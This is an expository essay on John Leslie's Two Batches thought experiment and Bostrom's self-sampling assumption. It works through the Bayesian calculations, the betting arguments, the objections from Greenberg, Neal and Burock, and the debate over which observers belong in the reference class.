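# The Two Batches thought experiment in Leslie and Bostrom

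## The case and where it comes from

Two Batches is a thought experiment about what a person can infer from her own sex. The philosopher John Leslie devised it for *The End of the World* (1996, pp. 222–3), his book on human extinction, and Nick Bostrom named it four years later. It belongs to the literature on anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that evidence requires someone to exist who is in a position to gather it. Philosophers in this field disagree about how a reasoner should allow for that fact, and they test their rules on small artificial cases like this one.

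In Two Batches, planners commit themselves to rearing humans in two batches. The first is three people, all of one sex. The second, to be reared many centuries later, is five thousand people, all of the other sex. A woman learns that she is one of these 5,003 people, but not which centuries the planners chose. Leslie, as quoted in Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002), holds that she can still conclude that "the large batch was to be female, almost certainly".

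She knows that the plan was firm, that the small batch came first and the large one many centuries later, how many people each batch contains, and that each is all of one sex. Her only other information is that she is in one of the two batches and is female. She does not know which sex the planners assigned to the large batch, or the dates planned for each batch. She may know what year it is, but without those dates she cannot tell from the year whether she is in the early batch or the late one. If she had them, she could work out her batch from the current year, and there would be no puzzle.

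The reader has to supply two further conditions that the quoted passage leaves out. The woman must have no way of counting her companions, since someone reared with only two others would immediately know her batch. She must also know of no reason why the planners would have favoured one sex for the large batch. Leslie does not mention a coin toss or any other method by which they chose.

Leslie's verdict is about the woman's *credence*, her degree of belief expressed as a probability. "Almost certainly" means a credence close to 1 that the five thousand are women.

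### Leslie's case, Bostrom's name

The Two Batches case is John Leslie's, though readers who meet it in Bostrom's writing can easily take it for Bostrom's own. The name first appears in Bostrom's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), which has a short section headed "Two Batches". The section consists of a line of introduction crediting Leslie, the quotation, and a paragraph of comment. When the thesis became a book, the 2002 chapter made Leslie's authorship clearer by placing the case under the heading "Two thought experiments by John Leslie", with the name "Two Batches" in brackets just before the quotation.

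The quotation is the same in both, including the cut. Bostrom quotes the set-up, the verdict and a remark about how the bets would turn out if everyone in the experiment reasoned as the woman does. After an ellipsis, the quotation resumes with Leslie's warning against one objection, which appeals to the woman's genes. A capital letter in square brackets marks where Bostrom picks up Leslie's sentence partway through.

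Leslie's book used the case to defend the doomsday argument, whereas Bostrom's used it to explore how widely a certain rule of reasoning applies. The structure of Bostrom's book, *Anthropic Bias* (2002), reflects this purpose, with the thought experiments in chapter 4 and the doomsday argument in chapter 6.

According to the doomsday argument, our early *birth rank*, or position in the order of all human births, should raise our credence that humanity will end soon. In *The end is nigh*, a newspaper piece published a month before his book, Leslie (1996) reasoned that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so we are rather ordinary if humanity dies out in the next century. If it lasts for many more centuries, or spreads through the galaxy, then perhaps one human in 10,000, or fewer than one in ten million, will have lived when we do. Leslie thought we should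 be reluctant to believe ourselves so exceptional when an alternative is fairly easy to believe. His own estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries rose from about 5% to 40% once he took the argument into account.

According to Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter found the argument first but did not publish it, and Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989.

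Leslie also has a case of one hundred women split into groups of 95 and five, which is a different puzzle from Two Batches. It concerns whether a woman inside the experiment and an onlooker outside it should arrive at different odds. Bostrom discusses it in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, chapter 8 of the book.

### Reasoning as if one were a random sample

Leslie's guiding thought, in a 1990 passage that *The Doomsday Argument* reproduces, was that people should take their own place in the world to be "fairly typical" unless they have reason to believe otherwise. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, Mark Greenberg complained that Leslie never explains what "typical" means. He added that assuming we are typical in the sense Leslie needs amounts to assuming that we can treat ourselves as randomly selected, an assumption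 he thought Leslie had no right to make.

Bostrom responded to the vagueness by stating the assumption as an explicit rule. The *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, says that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers in one's *reference class*. The reference class is defined as the set of observers from which one should reason as if one had been randomly drawn. These definitions are circular, and neither settles who is in the set. In the thesis, Bostrom began with the broadest class, all observers who will ever have existed, but said he would later allow smaller ones. Cases that test the choice of reference class are therefore important, and Two Batches is one of them.

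SSA only fixes certain conditional credences, namely how strongly you should expect to have some property given the share of people in your class who have it. The rule includes the words "as if" because SSA does not presuppose a lottery that hands out lives. Bostrom insists in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that it does not even imply that you could have been someone else, such as a sixteenth-century human.

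His illustration uses nationality. Suppose Americans and Swedes are in one reference class. SSA then makes it more probable in advance that you are an American, because there are more Americans. It does not imply that a man on the Stockholm underground with a Swedish newspaper and a Swedish passport is probably an American, since he has direct evidence that he isn't. But if he were unsure which of the two countries had more people, being a Swede would be some evidence that Sweden did, and learning more about himself, such as his family tree or his genome, would not weaken that evidence. Two Batches has the same structure, with sex in place of nationality and a much more lopsided pair of numbers.

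The literature often discusses SSA alongside the *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) contains an early version, called the "self-indication axiom". Suppose a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin and creates one man if it lands tails, two if it lands heads. A man finds himself in a dark room, knowing only this. If he accepts SIA, his credence in heads should be 2/3 rather than 1/2, because twice as many people exist if the coin landed heads.

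Bostrom rejects SIA, as did Leslie, who argued against it on pages 224–8 of his book, right after the pages with the two batches. The dispute matters a great deal for the doomsday argument, but it doesn't affect the woman's question. The experiment contains 5,003 people whether the large batch is female or male, so SIA, which favours hypotheses on which more people exist, favours neither.

### Dungeon and Emeralds

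Bostrom leads up to Two Batches with two easier cases, and his claim about it is mostly that it differs little from them.

Bostrom calls the easier of the two Dungeon (Prison in his thesis). The whole world is a dungeon with one hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners all know this, but none can see the colour of their own cell. Bostrom argues that a prisoner should have 90% credence that their cell is blue, because 90% of all observers are in blue cells and the prisoner has nothing else to go on. He reports that most people he has asked agree.

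Besides appealing to agreement, Bostrom argues that a prisoner's credence that her cell is blue should match the proportion of blue cells. Suppose the number of blue cells rises to 91, then 92, and so on. At one hundred, she can deduce that hers is blue. It would be odd if her credence stayed at one half until then and jumped to certainty at the last cell. Matching credence to the proportion avoids this jump. Bostrom also has arguments from betting, which carry over to the later cases.

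How the prisoners got into their cells makes no difference, provided they know nothing about it that hints at a colour. They may have drawn lots, picked their own cells before a wheel of fortune decided which ones to paint, or been there since the beginning of the universe, placed by laws of nature that they cannot work out. The example depends on the prisoner's uncertainty, not on any physical chance. This matters for Two Batches, because nobody randomly assigned the 5,003 people to their centuries.

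Dungeon alone only weakly supports SSA in particular, as Bostrom concedes in a footnote. A modest principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to any two hypotheses when there is no reason to prefer one of them, also yields 90%. Still, Dungeon provides a starting point that hardly anyone disputes, which is that credence should follow the proportion when there is no other relevant information.

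Emeralds is Leslie's own case, from page 20 of his book, where he used it to answer an objection to the doomsday argument. Three humans each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, when a different set of people is alive, five thousand humans each receive one. You have an emerald but don't know which of the two centuries you are in. Of the 5,003 people who ever get an emerald, 5,000 are in the later century. If credence follows the proportion, you should be about 99.94% confident that you are too, which Leslie calls the sensible bet.

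Dungeon's prisoners all exist at the same time, but the people in Emeralds live in different centuries. Someone could therefore accept the 90% in Dungeon while refusing to count people who are long dead or not yet born. Greenberg objected to the doomsday argument in roughly this way, arguing that we must be alive when we think about our place in history, so only people alive now should count. Bostrom answers that being alive at a certain time does not entail knowing what time it is. If you cannot tell your own state apart from those of observers in other centuries, excluding some of them from the reference class means giving zero credence to being one of them, and you have no grounds for ruling that out. This reply is hard to fault in Emeralds, because the person with the emerald does not know which group she is in.

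The thesis version of Emeralds also stipulates that the people in the two batches are the only observers ever to exist. Bostrom jokes that one could invent an evil mollusk that replaced the brains of the generations in between with clockwork. The book drops the stipulation, but the answer stays the same because you already know that you have an emerald, and 5,000 of the 5,003 people with emeralds live in the later century, however many others have none.

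Two Batches keeps the numbers and the gap of centuries from Emeralds but makes the two groups differ in sex, and therefore in their genes. The argument from indistinguishable states, which worked in Emeralds, fails here because the woman knows she is not one of the men. If she should still reason as if drawn from all 5,003 people, then a reference class can include people whom one is certain not to be. Bostrom accepts this and concludes that members of both sexes can share a class.

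Two Batches makes a second change, which he does not discuss in his comments on the case. The prisoner in Dungeon knows how many cells are blue, and the person with the emerald knows how many emeralds were handed out in each century. Both know everything relevant about how their world is arranged except their own place in it. The woman in Two Batches does not know which sex the planners chose for the large batch, so she has to infer a fact about the arrangement from something she knows about herself. Leslie needed an inference in that direction because the doomsday argument also starts from something people know about themselves, their birth rank, and ends with a conclusion about how many humans will ever live.

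## Why the woman should bet on the large batch

Leslie gave his verdict without a calculation, but it is easy to add one. Either the planners made the large batch female, so that 5,000 of the 5,003 people are women, or they made it male, so that only three are. The woman's *prior* is her credence in each possibility before she considers her own sex. Since she knows of no reason for the planners to favour one sex, her prior is one half for each.

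She also needs to know how strongly she should expect to be female in each case. SSA gives her these numbers once she has a reference class. Take the *wide class*, which contains all 5,003 people in the experiment, men included. If she reasons as if she were a random draw from them, her credence in being female should be 5000/5003 if the large batch is female and 3/5003 if it is male. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, then gives:

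P(large batch female | I am female) = (1/2 × 5000/5003) ÷ (1/2 × 5000/5003 + 1/2 × 3/5003) = 5000/5003, or about 99.94%.

The fraction is the same as in Emeralds, where it was the share of recipients who live in the later century. In Two Batches it matches the share of people in the large batch only because the priors are equal. Being female is about 1,667 times as probable if the large batch is female, so her evidence multiplies her prior odds by 1,667. She can therefore still conclude that the large batch is "almost certainly" female despite a fairly strong suspicion that the planners preferred a male one, though not despite an overwhelming one. If she had heard of such a preference and her prior for a female large batch was only 1%, her odds would go from 1:99 to 5,000:297, a credence of about 94.4%. With a prior of 0.1% she would end up at 62.5%, and with a prior of 3 in 5,003 she would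 be exactly undecided.

### Five thousand winners and three losers

Leslie argued by counting bets. If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch is of their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose, whichever sex the planners chose.

In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom accepts the conclusion of arguments like this but calls them incomplete, because a policy can produce many winners without anybody having a reason to follow it. For Dungeon, he imagines a rule that assigns each prisoner the correct bet by name, with red for Harry Smith, blue for Geraldine Truman, and so on. This rule wins every bet, whereas following SSA wins 90% of them. But the prisoners can't distinguish it from similar lists that match names to colours differently, and on average those lists do no better than a coin toss. In Two Batches, a similar rule could simply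 have everyone bet that the large batch is female. If it is, all 5,003 people win, three more than under Leslie's policy, but they all lose if it is male, and nobody in the experiment can tell in advance which it will be.

Counting winners also doesn't determine how confident anyone should be. A woman who was completely certain that the large batch shared her sex would place the same bet as one who was 99.94% confident. Bostrom objects to such certainty because it would lead people to accept a bet at any odds, however much they stood to lose. They also could never learn that they were wrong, because Bayes' theorem cannot raise a credence of zero.

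In his repair for Dungeon, the prisoners should all have the same credence because their evidence does not differ in any relevant way. Only a shared credence of 90% prevents an outsider from betting against them so that they are collectively guaranteed to lose money.

Suppose everyone in Two Batches will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the large batch is of that person's sex, at a price of £q, where q is their credence that it will pay. If all 5,003 people buy, they spend £5,003q and collect £5,000, whichever sex the planners chose for the large batch. As a group, they are certain to lose money if q is above 5000/5003. If q is lower, a bookmaker can make them lose by buying tickets from them instead. At 50p each, for example, the group would take in £2,501.50 and have to pay out £5,000. They break even only at q = 5000/5003.

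The first step carries over less well. The men and women in the two batches have different evidence, since each person knows their own sex. With even priors their positions are at least symmetrical, so a shared credence is reasonable. With the 1% prior, however, the women should be 94.4% confident that the large batch shares their sex, and the men 99.9994% confident. They have no shared credence for a bookmaker to exploit, yet Leslie's policy produces five thousand winners and three losers. His count is the same whatever the prior, so it cannot establish the figure of 99.94% by itself.

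Betting arguments also depend on an assumption about what people want. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows that how much someone should pay for a bet can depend on whose winnings they care about. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, wiping her memory of the first waking before the second. At each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the winnings from every waking, she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound, because her profit doubles if the coin lands tails. If she averages them, she should pay no more than 50p.

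Suppose each woman in Two Batches can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the large batch is female. The women all have the same information, so suppose they all decide alike. A woman who cares about the women's total winnings should pay up to 99.94p, since five thousand women profit if the large batch is female and only three lose if it is male. A woman who cares about their average winnings should pay at most 50p, because the number of women makes no difference to an average.

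It is less clear what a selfish woman should pay. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. The first kind of selfish person ignores any outcome in which she does not exist, and bets like someone who adds up the winnings. The second also cares about whichever indistinguishable person would exist in her place, and bets like someone who averages them. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here and that one should work out the right decision directly. One can keep the probabilities and still accept that Leslie's bets support his answer only given some view about whose winnings matter. For the selfish woman, that view involves whether she would have existed if the planners had chosen the other way round.

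### "My genes are female"

The same issue underlies the objection that Leslie warned against. In his wording, the woman must not say, "My genes are female, so I have to observe myself to be female". She would say this whether the female batch was large or small, and so conclude that her sex is no evidence of the batch's size.

It is true that her genes are female, that people with female genes generally find themselves to be female, and that an observation favours neither hypothesis if it was certain on both. The problem is the claim that she was bound to make this observation on either plan. Her genes guarantee only that she is female *if she exists*. For the observation to be certain on both plans, this very woman would have to exist on both.

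At most three women could exist on both plans, since only three exist if the small batch is female. Suppose the planners had three particular female embryos that they would use in any case, and would add 4,997 others if the large batch was to be female. A woman who knew that she came from one of the three should keep her credence at one half. The wide class gives the same result, because her credence in being one of those three women is 3/5003 on either plan. But Leslie's woman doesn't know this about herself. If the large batch is female, 4,997 of its 5,000 members would be wrong to assume that they would have existed anyway. The timing makes the assumption even stranger, because the small batch always comes first. For her to exist on both plans, either her birth or the whole schedule would have to shift by centuries.

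The woman still gets Leslie's answer if she treats her genes as part of who she is but allows that she might never have existed. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers a person recruited for an experiment who doesn't know how many other subjects there are. If the experimenters recruit n people from a pool of M, each has an n/M chance of taking part, so being recruited is evidence that the experiment is large. If the planners likewise draw from a pool of M possible women, the chance that they rear this particular one is 5000/M if the large batch is female and 3/M if it is male. M cancels, so with even priors her credence that she is in the large batch is again 5000/5003.

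Leslie and Bostrom can't comfortably use this route, because it treats her existence as evidence and counts merely possible women. SIA rests on the same reasoning, and they both reject it. Bostrom argues that one should reason as if drawn only from people who actually exist, since nobody could find out that she doesn't exist, whereas someone the experimenters fail to recruit can notice that she wasn't recruited. Olum (2000) takes the other side in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* and includes possible observers in the calculation. The woman's number is the same on either view.

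Bostrom gives a different answer, which also underlies his remark about the Swede's genome. A ball drawn at random from an urn is still a random sample after someone reads its number or even examines its molecules under an atomic force microscope. Of everything in the woman's genome, only her sex bears on what the planners chose.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, offers a helpful test, asking what the set-up guaranteed. If someone guarantees in advance that you will be wearing a red jacket, you learn nothing from seeing red. If they guarantee only that you will have a jacket, its colour may be evidence. Leslie's woman learns that she is one of the people in the experiment, but nothing in the story guarantees that she would be female, and the genes objection adds that guarantee.

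### Nobody was drawn from an urn

Mark Greenberg raised a more basic objection in his 1999 review in the London Review of Books. He directed it at the doomsday argument, so using it against Two Batches extends it to a different target.

Greenberg starts with an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. Drawing ball 3 favours the smaller number, because ball 3 is ten times as likely to come up if there are only 10 balls. But this works only if every ball is equally likely to be drawn. If balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they sink out of reach, drawing ball 3 is no evidence of how many there are. The inference doesn't carry over to us, because nobody has drawn us at random from all the humans who will ever live.

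He also criticises Leslie's habit of counting winners and losers, because the proportions in a population need not match anyone's individual chances. A higher proportion of Floridians than Georgians could die each year even if every individual would be safer in Florida, because Florida's population is older. And he finds it far from obvious that you could, in any relevant sense, have been born at another point in history.

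All of this seems to apply to the woman. No lottery placed her in a batch. If she could not have been a man or lived in a different century, it is hard to see what her "chance of being female" could mean, yet the calculation by Bayes' theorem uses two such chances.

In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Bostrom (2001) replies that Greenberg confuses chance with credence. He doubts that there was ever a well-defined chance of his having a particular birth rank. Since SSA concerns only credences, the point about Florida is true but irrelevant.

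To show that such credences make sense, Bostrom imagines someone who forgets her birth rank and later relearns it. For Two Batches, suppose the woman has forgotten her sex. She knows the batch sizes but has no evidence about which batch she is in. If a reliable person told her that the large batch was female, she should be 5000/5003 confident that she was a woman. She needs no theory about whether she could have been a man, because she doesn't know whether she is one. When she remembers that she is a woman, coherence requires her credence that the large batch is female to rise, because learning that she was a man would have lowered it. Bostrom then argues that someone who never forgot has the same information, so she should have the same credence.

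That last step is the most open to question, because a woman who has always known her sex might deny that what she would have believed with amnesia should affect what she believes now. But the objection that nobody was randomly selected gives her no reason to deny this, since the woman with amnesia was not randomly selected either.

Greenberg's further argument, about existence, has much less force here. He notes that drawing a particular ball favours the smaller urn only if that ball was certain to be in the urn either way, and that we cannot assume we would have existed if there had been far fewer humans. In the doomsday argument, allowing for this can cancel the shift towards early extinction. But in Two Batches the total is 5,003 on both plans, and the possibility that this particular woman would not have existed favours a large female batch.

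Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, makes the related objection that assumptions about sampling are empirical claims with testable consequences. Bostrom can partly agree. If the woman learned that she came from one of the three embryos that the planners would have used anyway, she should use that fact, just as a prisoner in Dungeon should use any clue about how she got her cell. They still disagree about whether she may treat all 5,003 places alike when she knows nothing about the process.

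### Burock's green balls

Burock thinks this problem isn't specific to observers. He restates Emeralds with one group of three green balls and another of five thousand. You have one of the balls and don't know which group it came from. If you treat it as a random sample from all the green balls, the probability that it came from the larger group is 5000/5003, as in Emeralds. He proposes a general sampling assumption, which is that when nobody has specified how an object was selected, you should reason as if it were a random sample from its reference class. SSA is then the special case in which the objects are observers.

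In a version of Two Batches with balls, the answer depends on how your ball was selected. One box contains three balls of one colour, another contains five thousand of a second colour, and you are holding a green ball. If someone mixed all the balls together and drew one, the green balls almost certainly came from the large box. If they had always intended to give you a green ball, you have learned nothing about which box held the green balls, as in the genes objection. You have also learned nothing if they tossed a coin to choose a box and then took a ball from it, since green was equally likely either way. Burock makes the same point with a box of one marble and a box of a hundred, where it matters whether someone picks a box first or picks from all the marbles at once.

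If you are given a ball, you can usually ask someone how it was chosen. Bostrom accepts that no physical mechanism selects observers, but Burock replies that you could also wake up and find a ball beside you, with nobody to ask. He concludes that defenders of SSA must either explain what makes observers metaphysically special or admit that they are doing ordinary statistics, which would work equally well for ants or robots.

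Bostrom has a reason to leave some objects out of the reference class. Nobody can be unsure whether she is a person or a rock, so including rocks would not represent any uncertainty she has about herself. This explains why a rule about one's own identity should count only observers, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic in Two Batches depends on anything special about them. Anyone willing to assign a probability to where a ball came from has little reason not to do the same for the woman, and anyone who first wants to know how the ball was chosen should ask the same about her.

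## Who belongs in the reference class

The woman's credence of 99.94% came from using the wide class, which includes the men. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom reasons in the opposite direction. He starts from Leslie's verdict and infers that both sexes belong in the same class. If the same argument works for a batch of short people and a batch of tall people, then height doesn't affect who belongs in the class either. He extends the argument to batches that are black and white, rich and poor, famous and obscure, and fierce and meek. Someone who accepts the verdict in every version already has a very broad class.

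Bostrom doesn't show what happens if the woman leaves the men out. Suppose she uses the women-only class. It has 5,000 members if the large batch is female and three if it is male, but in both cases they are all women. She should therefore be certain of being female whatever the planners chose, and Bayes' theorem gives:

P(large batch female | I am female) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

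If the reference class contains only the women, she learns nothing from her sex, just as in the genes objection. So anyone who agrees with Leslie and uses SSA without SIA needs a wider class. Including people outside the experiment makes no further difference, provided that there are equally many of them on both plans. With a billion outsiders in the class, her credence in being a woman in the experiment is tiny on either plan, but the ratio still favours a large female batch by 5,000 to 3.

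Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, work through a similar case. Alice has spent her life in a jail cell and knows of Wales and the United States only from books, which never mentioned their populations. She was born in Wales. If she initially considers every possible split of the two countries' combined population equally likely, her birthplace should raise her credence that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. Her shift is much smaller than the woman's because she considers every split, while the woman considers only two very lopsided ones.

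Alice can also reason as if she were drawn from the whole United Kingdom and North America without changing her conclusion about Wales and the United States. But her reference class must include everyone her question is about. If she wants to know what proportion of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, a class smaller than the United Kingdom's population will mislead her. The woman in Two Batches wants to know whether women make up nearly all of the 5,003 people or hardly any, so by this standard she has to include the men.

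Ordinary estimates also use reference classes that include people whom one is certain not to be, odd as this may seem. In a comment under the forum post *an intro to anthropic reasoning using the boy or girl*, its author considers a genetic mutation that affects about 30% of the population. Most people would put their own chance of carrying it at 30%, which assumes that people without the mutation belong in their reference class.

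Two Batches conflicts with Bostrom's account of when the choice of reference class matters. He imagines Dungeon with polar bears in ten of the blue cells. A prisoner knows that she isn't a bear, so her credence in being in a blue cell should be 80/90 whether or not bears count as observers. Bostrom suggests that the choice becomes important when the total number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, and in a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he says these seem to be precisely the cases where it matters. But Two Batches has 5,003 observers on both plans, and changing the class still moves the answer from 1/2 to 99.94%, because the number of women differs between the plans.

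### Couples who cannot agree

Neal argues for a shared class without relying on intuitions about Leslie's case. He holds that companions with the same information should reach the same conclusion, and he works out what this requires when there are two types of observer.

To apply his formulas here, suppose that both batches live at the same time and that the planners pair off as many men and women as they can. Either plan produces three couples, and the planners tell those six people that they have been paired. A woman in a couple who uses the women-only class will reason that her chance of having a partner was 3 in 5,000 if the female batch is the large one and 100% if it is the small one. She becomes 99.94% confident that the large batch is male. Her partner, using a class of only men, becomes 99.94% confident that it is female. Even if they tell each other everything they know about the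 experiment, neither has a reason to change their mind.

With the wide class, the two partners in a couple agree. The chance of being a woman with a partner is 3/5003 on both plans, and so is the chance of being a man with one, so each partner gives each plan a probability of 1/2. They no longer have Leslie's near-certainty, and they shouldn't, because three such couples exist whichever sex the planners chose for the large batch.

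### Reaching the verdict without the men

Bostrom's inference fails for anyone who accepts SIA. Neal applies SIA by counting the observers in the reference class. If the class includes only women, it has five thousand members on one plan and three on the other, so SIA changes the woman's prior odds from 1:1 to 5000:3 in favor of the plan with more women. She was certain to be female on either plan, so her sex doesn't change these odds, and the probability of that plan is 5000/5003. If the class also includes men, SIA has no effect, as before, and her sex alone gives the same odds.

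Neal shows that, as long as the reference class includes everyone who might have had the same data, its size cancels out when someone uses SSA and SIA together. Only the number of observers with those data remains. Olum, who defends SIA, can therefore agree with Leslie about the bet without concluding anything about whether men and women share a class.

Neal prefers to use neither assumption. In his method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, you take account of everything you remember, however trivial, but ignore the fact that the memories are yours. Your evidence is only that *someone* with exactly these memories exists.

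In Two Batches, let ε be the chance that any given woman has exactly this woman's memories. If there are n women, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is very small, as it would be for people with ordinary lives, this is close to nε. The probability of her evidence is then about 5,000ε if the large batch is female and 3ε if it is male, so her credence that the large batch is female should again be about 5,000/5,003.

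The answer depends on those memories being rare. If the planners had given every woman the same blank mind, someone with that mind would exist under either plan, so this woman's credence would stay at 1/2. If each woman had an even chance of having this woman's memories, her credence would be only about 53%.

### The smallest possible class

Bostrom considers a similar idea in *Observation Selection Theory*. The *minimal class*, which he writes as ℜ0, contains only the *observer-moments* (brief time-segments of an observer) that one cannot tell apart from one's own. Someone with a pain in his toe is in a different minimal class from someone with a pain in his finger, because each can identify himself by his pain.

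If all the women in Two Batches are indistinguishable, the minimal class is the same as the women-only class, and the answer is 1/2. But real women have different memories and sensations, so it is uncertain whether anyone in exactly this woman's state will exist. If that state is rare, it is about 1,667 times as likely to occur among five thousand women as among three, so her credence should be close to 5000/5003. This is the same calculation as in Neal's full non-indexical conditioning. Brewer and colleagues also find that their method becomes Neal's if Alice includes only herself in the class.

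Narrowing the reference class from everyone to the women lowers the credence from 99.94% to 50%, but narrowing it further, to people in this woman's exact state of mind, can raise the credence again.

The minimal class leaves her little evidence when the women are all alike, and this is easy to overlook. The forum comment *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?* describes ten people in white rooms. One of them has a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. With the minimal class, a person who sees a red jacket has only the evidence that someone has one, which was certain either way. The commenter first thinks that this person should favour tails even with the minimal class, because red had a one in ten chance on heads and was certain on tails, but withdraws the argument at the end of the comment.

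Yet the women can move away from 1/2 by tossing coins that have nothing to do with the batches. Suppose they all wake with identical minds and each tosses a fair coin ten times. Any particular sequence has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Once a woman has seen her own sequence, her credence that the large batch is female rises to about 99.7%, whatever the sequence was. She could have predicted this rise before the first toss, when her credence was still supposed to be 1/2. The forum post *Anthropics* criticizes Neal's method for this mismatch between the probability you have now and the one you expect to have later. With the wide class, her credence is 99.94% both before and after the tosses.

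### Why Bostrom rejects it

Bostrom's own objection to the minimal class comes from cosmology. In a big enough universe, some observers will make almost any given observation, if only because of faulty instruments or delusions. Suppose that on one theory most observers measure the physical constants as we do, while on a rival theory only a deluded minority does. Our measurements ought to favour the first theory. But the minimal class contains only observers who see exactly what we see, so the probability of our observation is 1 on both theories. Bostrom proves that this happens for any theories that guarantee at least one observer with our evidence. He rejects the minimal class because we couldn't use observations to decide between such theories.

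Neal avoids the problem by limiting his method to universes small enough that someone else is unlikely to have exactly your memories. Within that limit, a theory on which more observers measure what we measure also makes it more probable that someone with our exact memories exists, so our measurements do count as evidence. Neal considers thought experiments about larger universes unreliable. Bostrom can't accept the restriction because he wants a rule that works for the very large universes cosmologists propose.

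Bostrom also gives a small example, Blackbeards & Whitebeards, which has the same structure as Two Batches. Three rooms contain one man each, and there are two equally probable theories about their beards. On the first theory, two men have black beards and one has a white beard, while on the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. Each man can see only his own beard. According to Bostrom, a man with a black beard should favour the first theory. If the reference class contains all three men, a black beard has a probability of 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so his credence in the first should be 2/3. With the minimal reference class, his credence stays at 1/2.

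That last figure depends on Bostrom's bracketed condition that the men can notice no differences between them except their beards. If each man instead has an even chance of a pain in his toe, the chance that at least one black-bearded man feels the pain is 3/4 on the first theory and 1/2 on the second. A black-bearded man should then have 60% credence in the first theory, whether or not his toe hurts. With rarer details, the figure approaches 2/3. The example therefore counts against the minimal class only when the men are nearly identical, and even then only for readers who already share Bostrom's view of the right answer. The cosmological objection is stronger, because even the rarest combination of details occurs more than once in a big enough universe.

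### Rocks, chimpanzees and uninformed men

The class can also be too wide. In one of Bostrom's cases, there is a man in the first of two rooms however a coin lands, and something is added to the second room if it lands heads. If that is another man and both men are in the class, then under SSA a man who learns that he is in the first room should have a credence of 1/3 in heads. If it is a rock, Bostrom thinks the man's credence should obviously be 1/2. Rocks can't bet or be mistaken, so the arguments for including people don't apply to them. Bostrom excludes armchairs, planets, plants and bacteria for the same reason.

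Statues could replace the men in Two Batches, so that one plan has 5,000 women and three statues and the other has three women and 5,000 statues. Under SSA alone, the woman's credence in the first plan then drops to 1/2, because she could only have been a woman. An advocate of SIA would stay at 99.94%, because the first plan still involves far more women.

Olum uses an example with chimpanzees to argue that this dependence is strange. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are human. Without SIA, your credence in heads should be about 99% if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and 50% if they don't. Olum objects that you would have to find out how intelligent chimpanzees are to set your credence, even though you already know that you aren't one.

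Bostrom leaves such cases open. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he lists four ways in which a being might be a borderline member:

- It may have limited intelligence, like a chimpanzee, a Neanderthal or a person who can't follow the reasoning behind SSA.
- It may not know about the experiment.
- It may be able to apply SSA but never happen to think of doing so.
- It may have an exotic kind of mind, like an angel, a superintelligent computer or a posthuman.

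He doesn't claim that each of these can disqualify someone, and he suspects that nobody could be too clever to belong. Lack of information is the one that matters most for Two Batches. Leslie's count of winners and losers assumes that everyone in the experiment can bet, but he doesn't say whether the planners tell everyone about it. If only the women hear of the plan, and uninformed people don't belong in the class, then the woman's reference class again contains only women, and her credence returns to 1/2.

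Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, proposes a general rule that the reference class should include exactly those observers you could be, given your background information. If the woman's background information includes her sex, she could only be one of the women. But one can set aside a fact to assess its importance as evidence. If she sets aside her sex, she could be any of the 5,003 people.

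Friederich warns that we can't always set aside a fact about ourselves and still judge a theory. Suppose a theory predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, far more numerous than humans. If they belong in the reference class, the fact that we are human is strong evidence against the theory. To include them, we would have to set aside that fact, and it's unclear what else we would have to set aside with it, such as the results from particle accelerators that humans built. Without all that knowledge, we could hardly say how plausible the theory was to begin with. The woman in Two Batches, however, can ignore her sex and still know everything about the plan. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to put men and women in one class, but a much weaker reason to add aliens.

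### Leslie's flexible class

Leslie was more relaxed about the choice of class. In passages that *The Doomsday Argument* quotes, he suggests that perhaps not much depends on it, and that we may fit the class to the question. We can count our much-modified descendants, "perhaps with three arms or with godlike intelligence", as human if we care about their future, or leave them out if we care only about two-armed humans.

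Bostrom explains the idea with an urn of coloured balls. If you want to estimate how many are red, you can set the boundary between red and pink wherever you like, as long as you classify your ball by the same boundary. Moving the boundary changes the question, but you still draw the ball from the whole urn. Leslie's proposal conflates the question with the set being sampled. If the woman asked how many women there were and chose the women-only class to match, she would get 1/2, and the verdict Leslie gave some forty pages earlier in his book would be wrong.

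*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a view close to Leslie's. It argues that its author, born at about 56°N, can belong to many reference classes at once, and that in each one the number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. On this view, each class supports an estimate of its own total, so having several is harmless.

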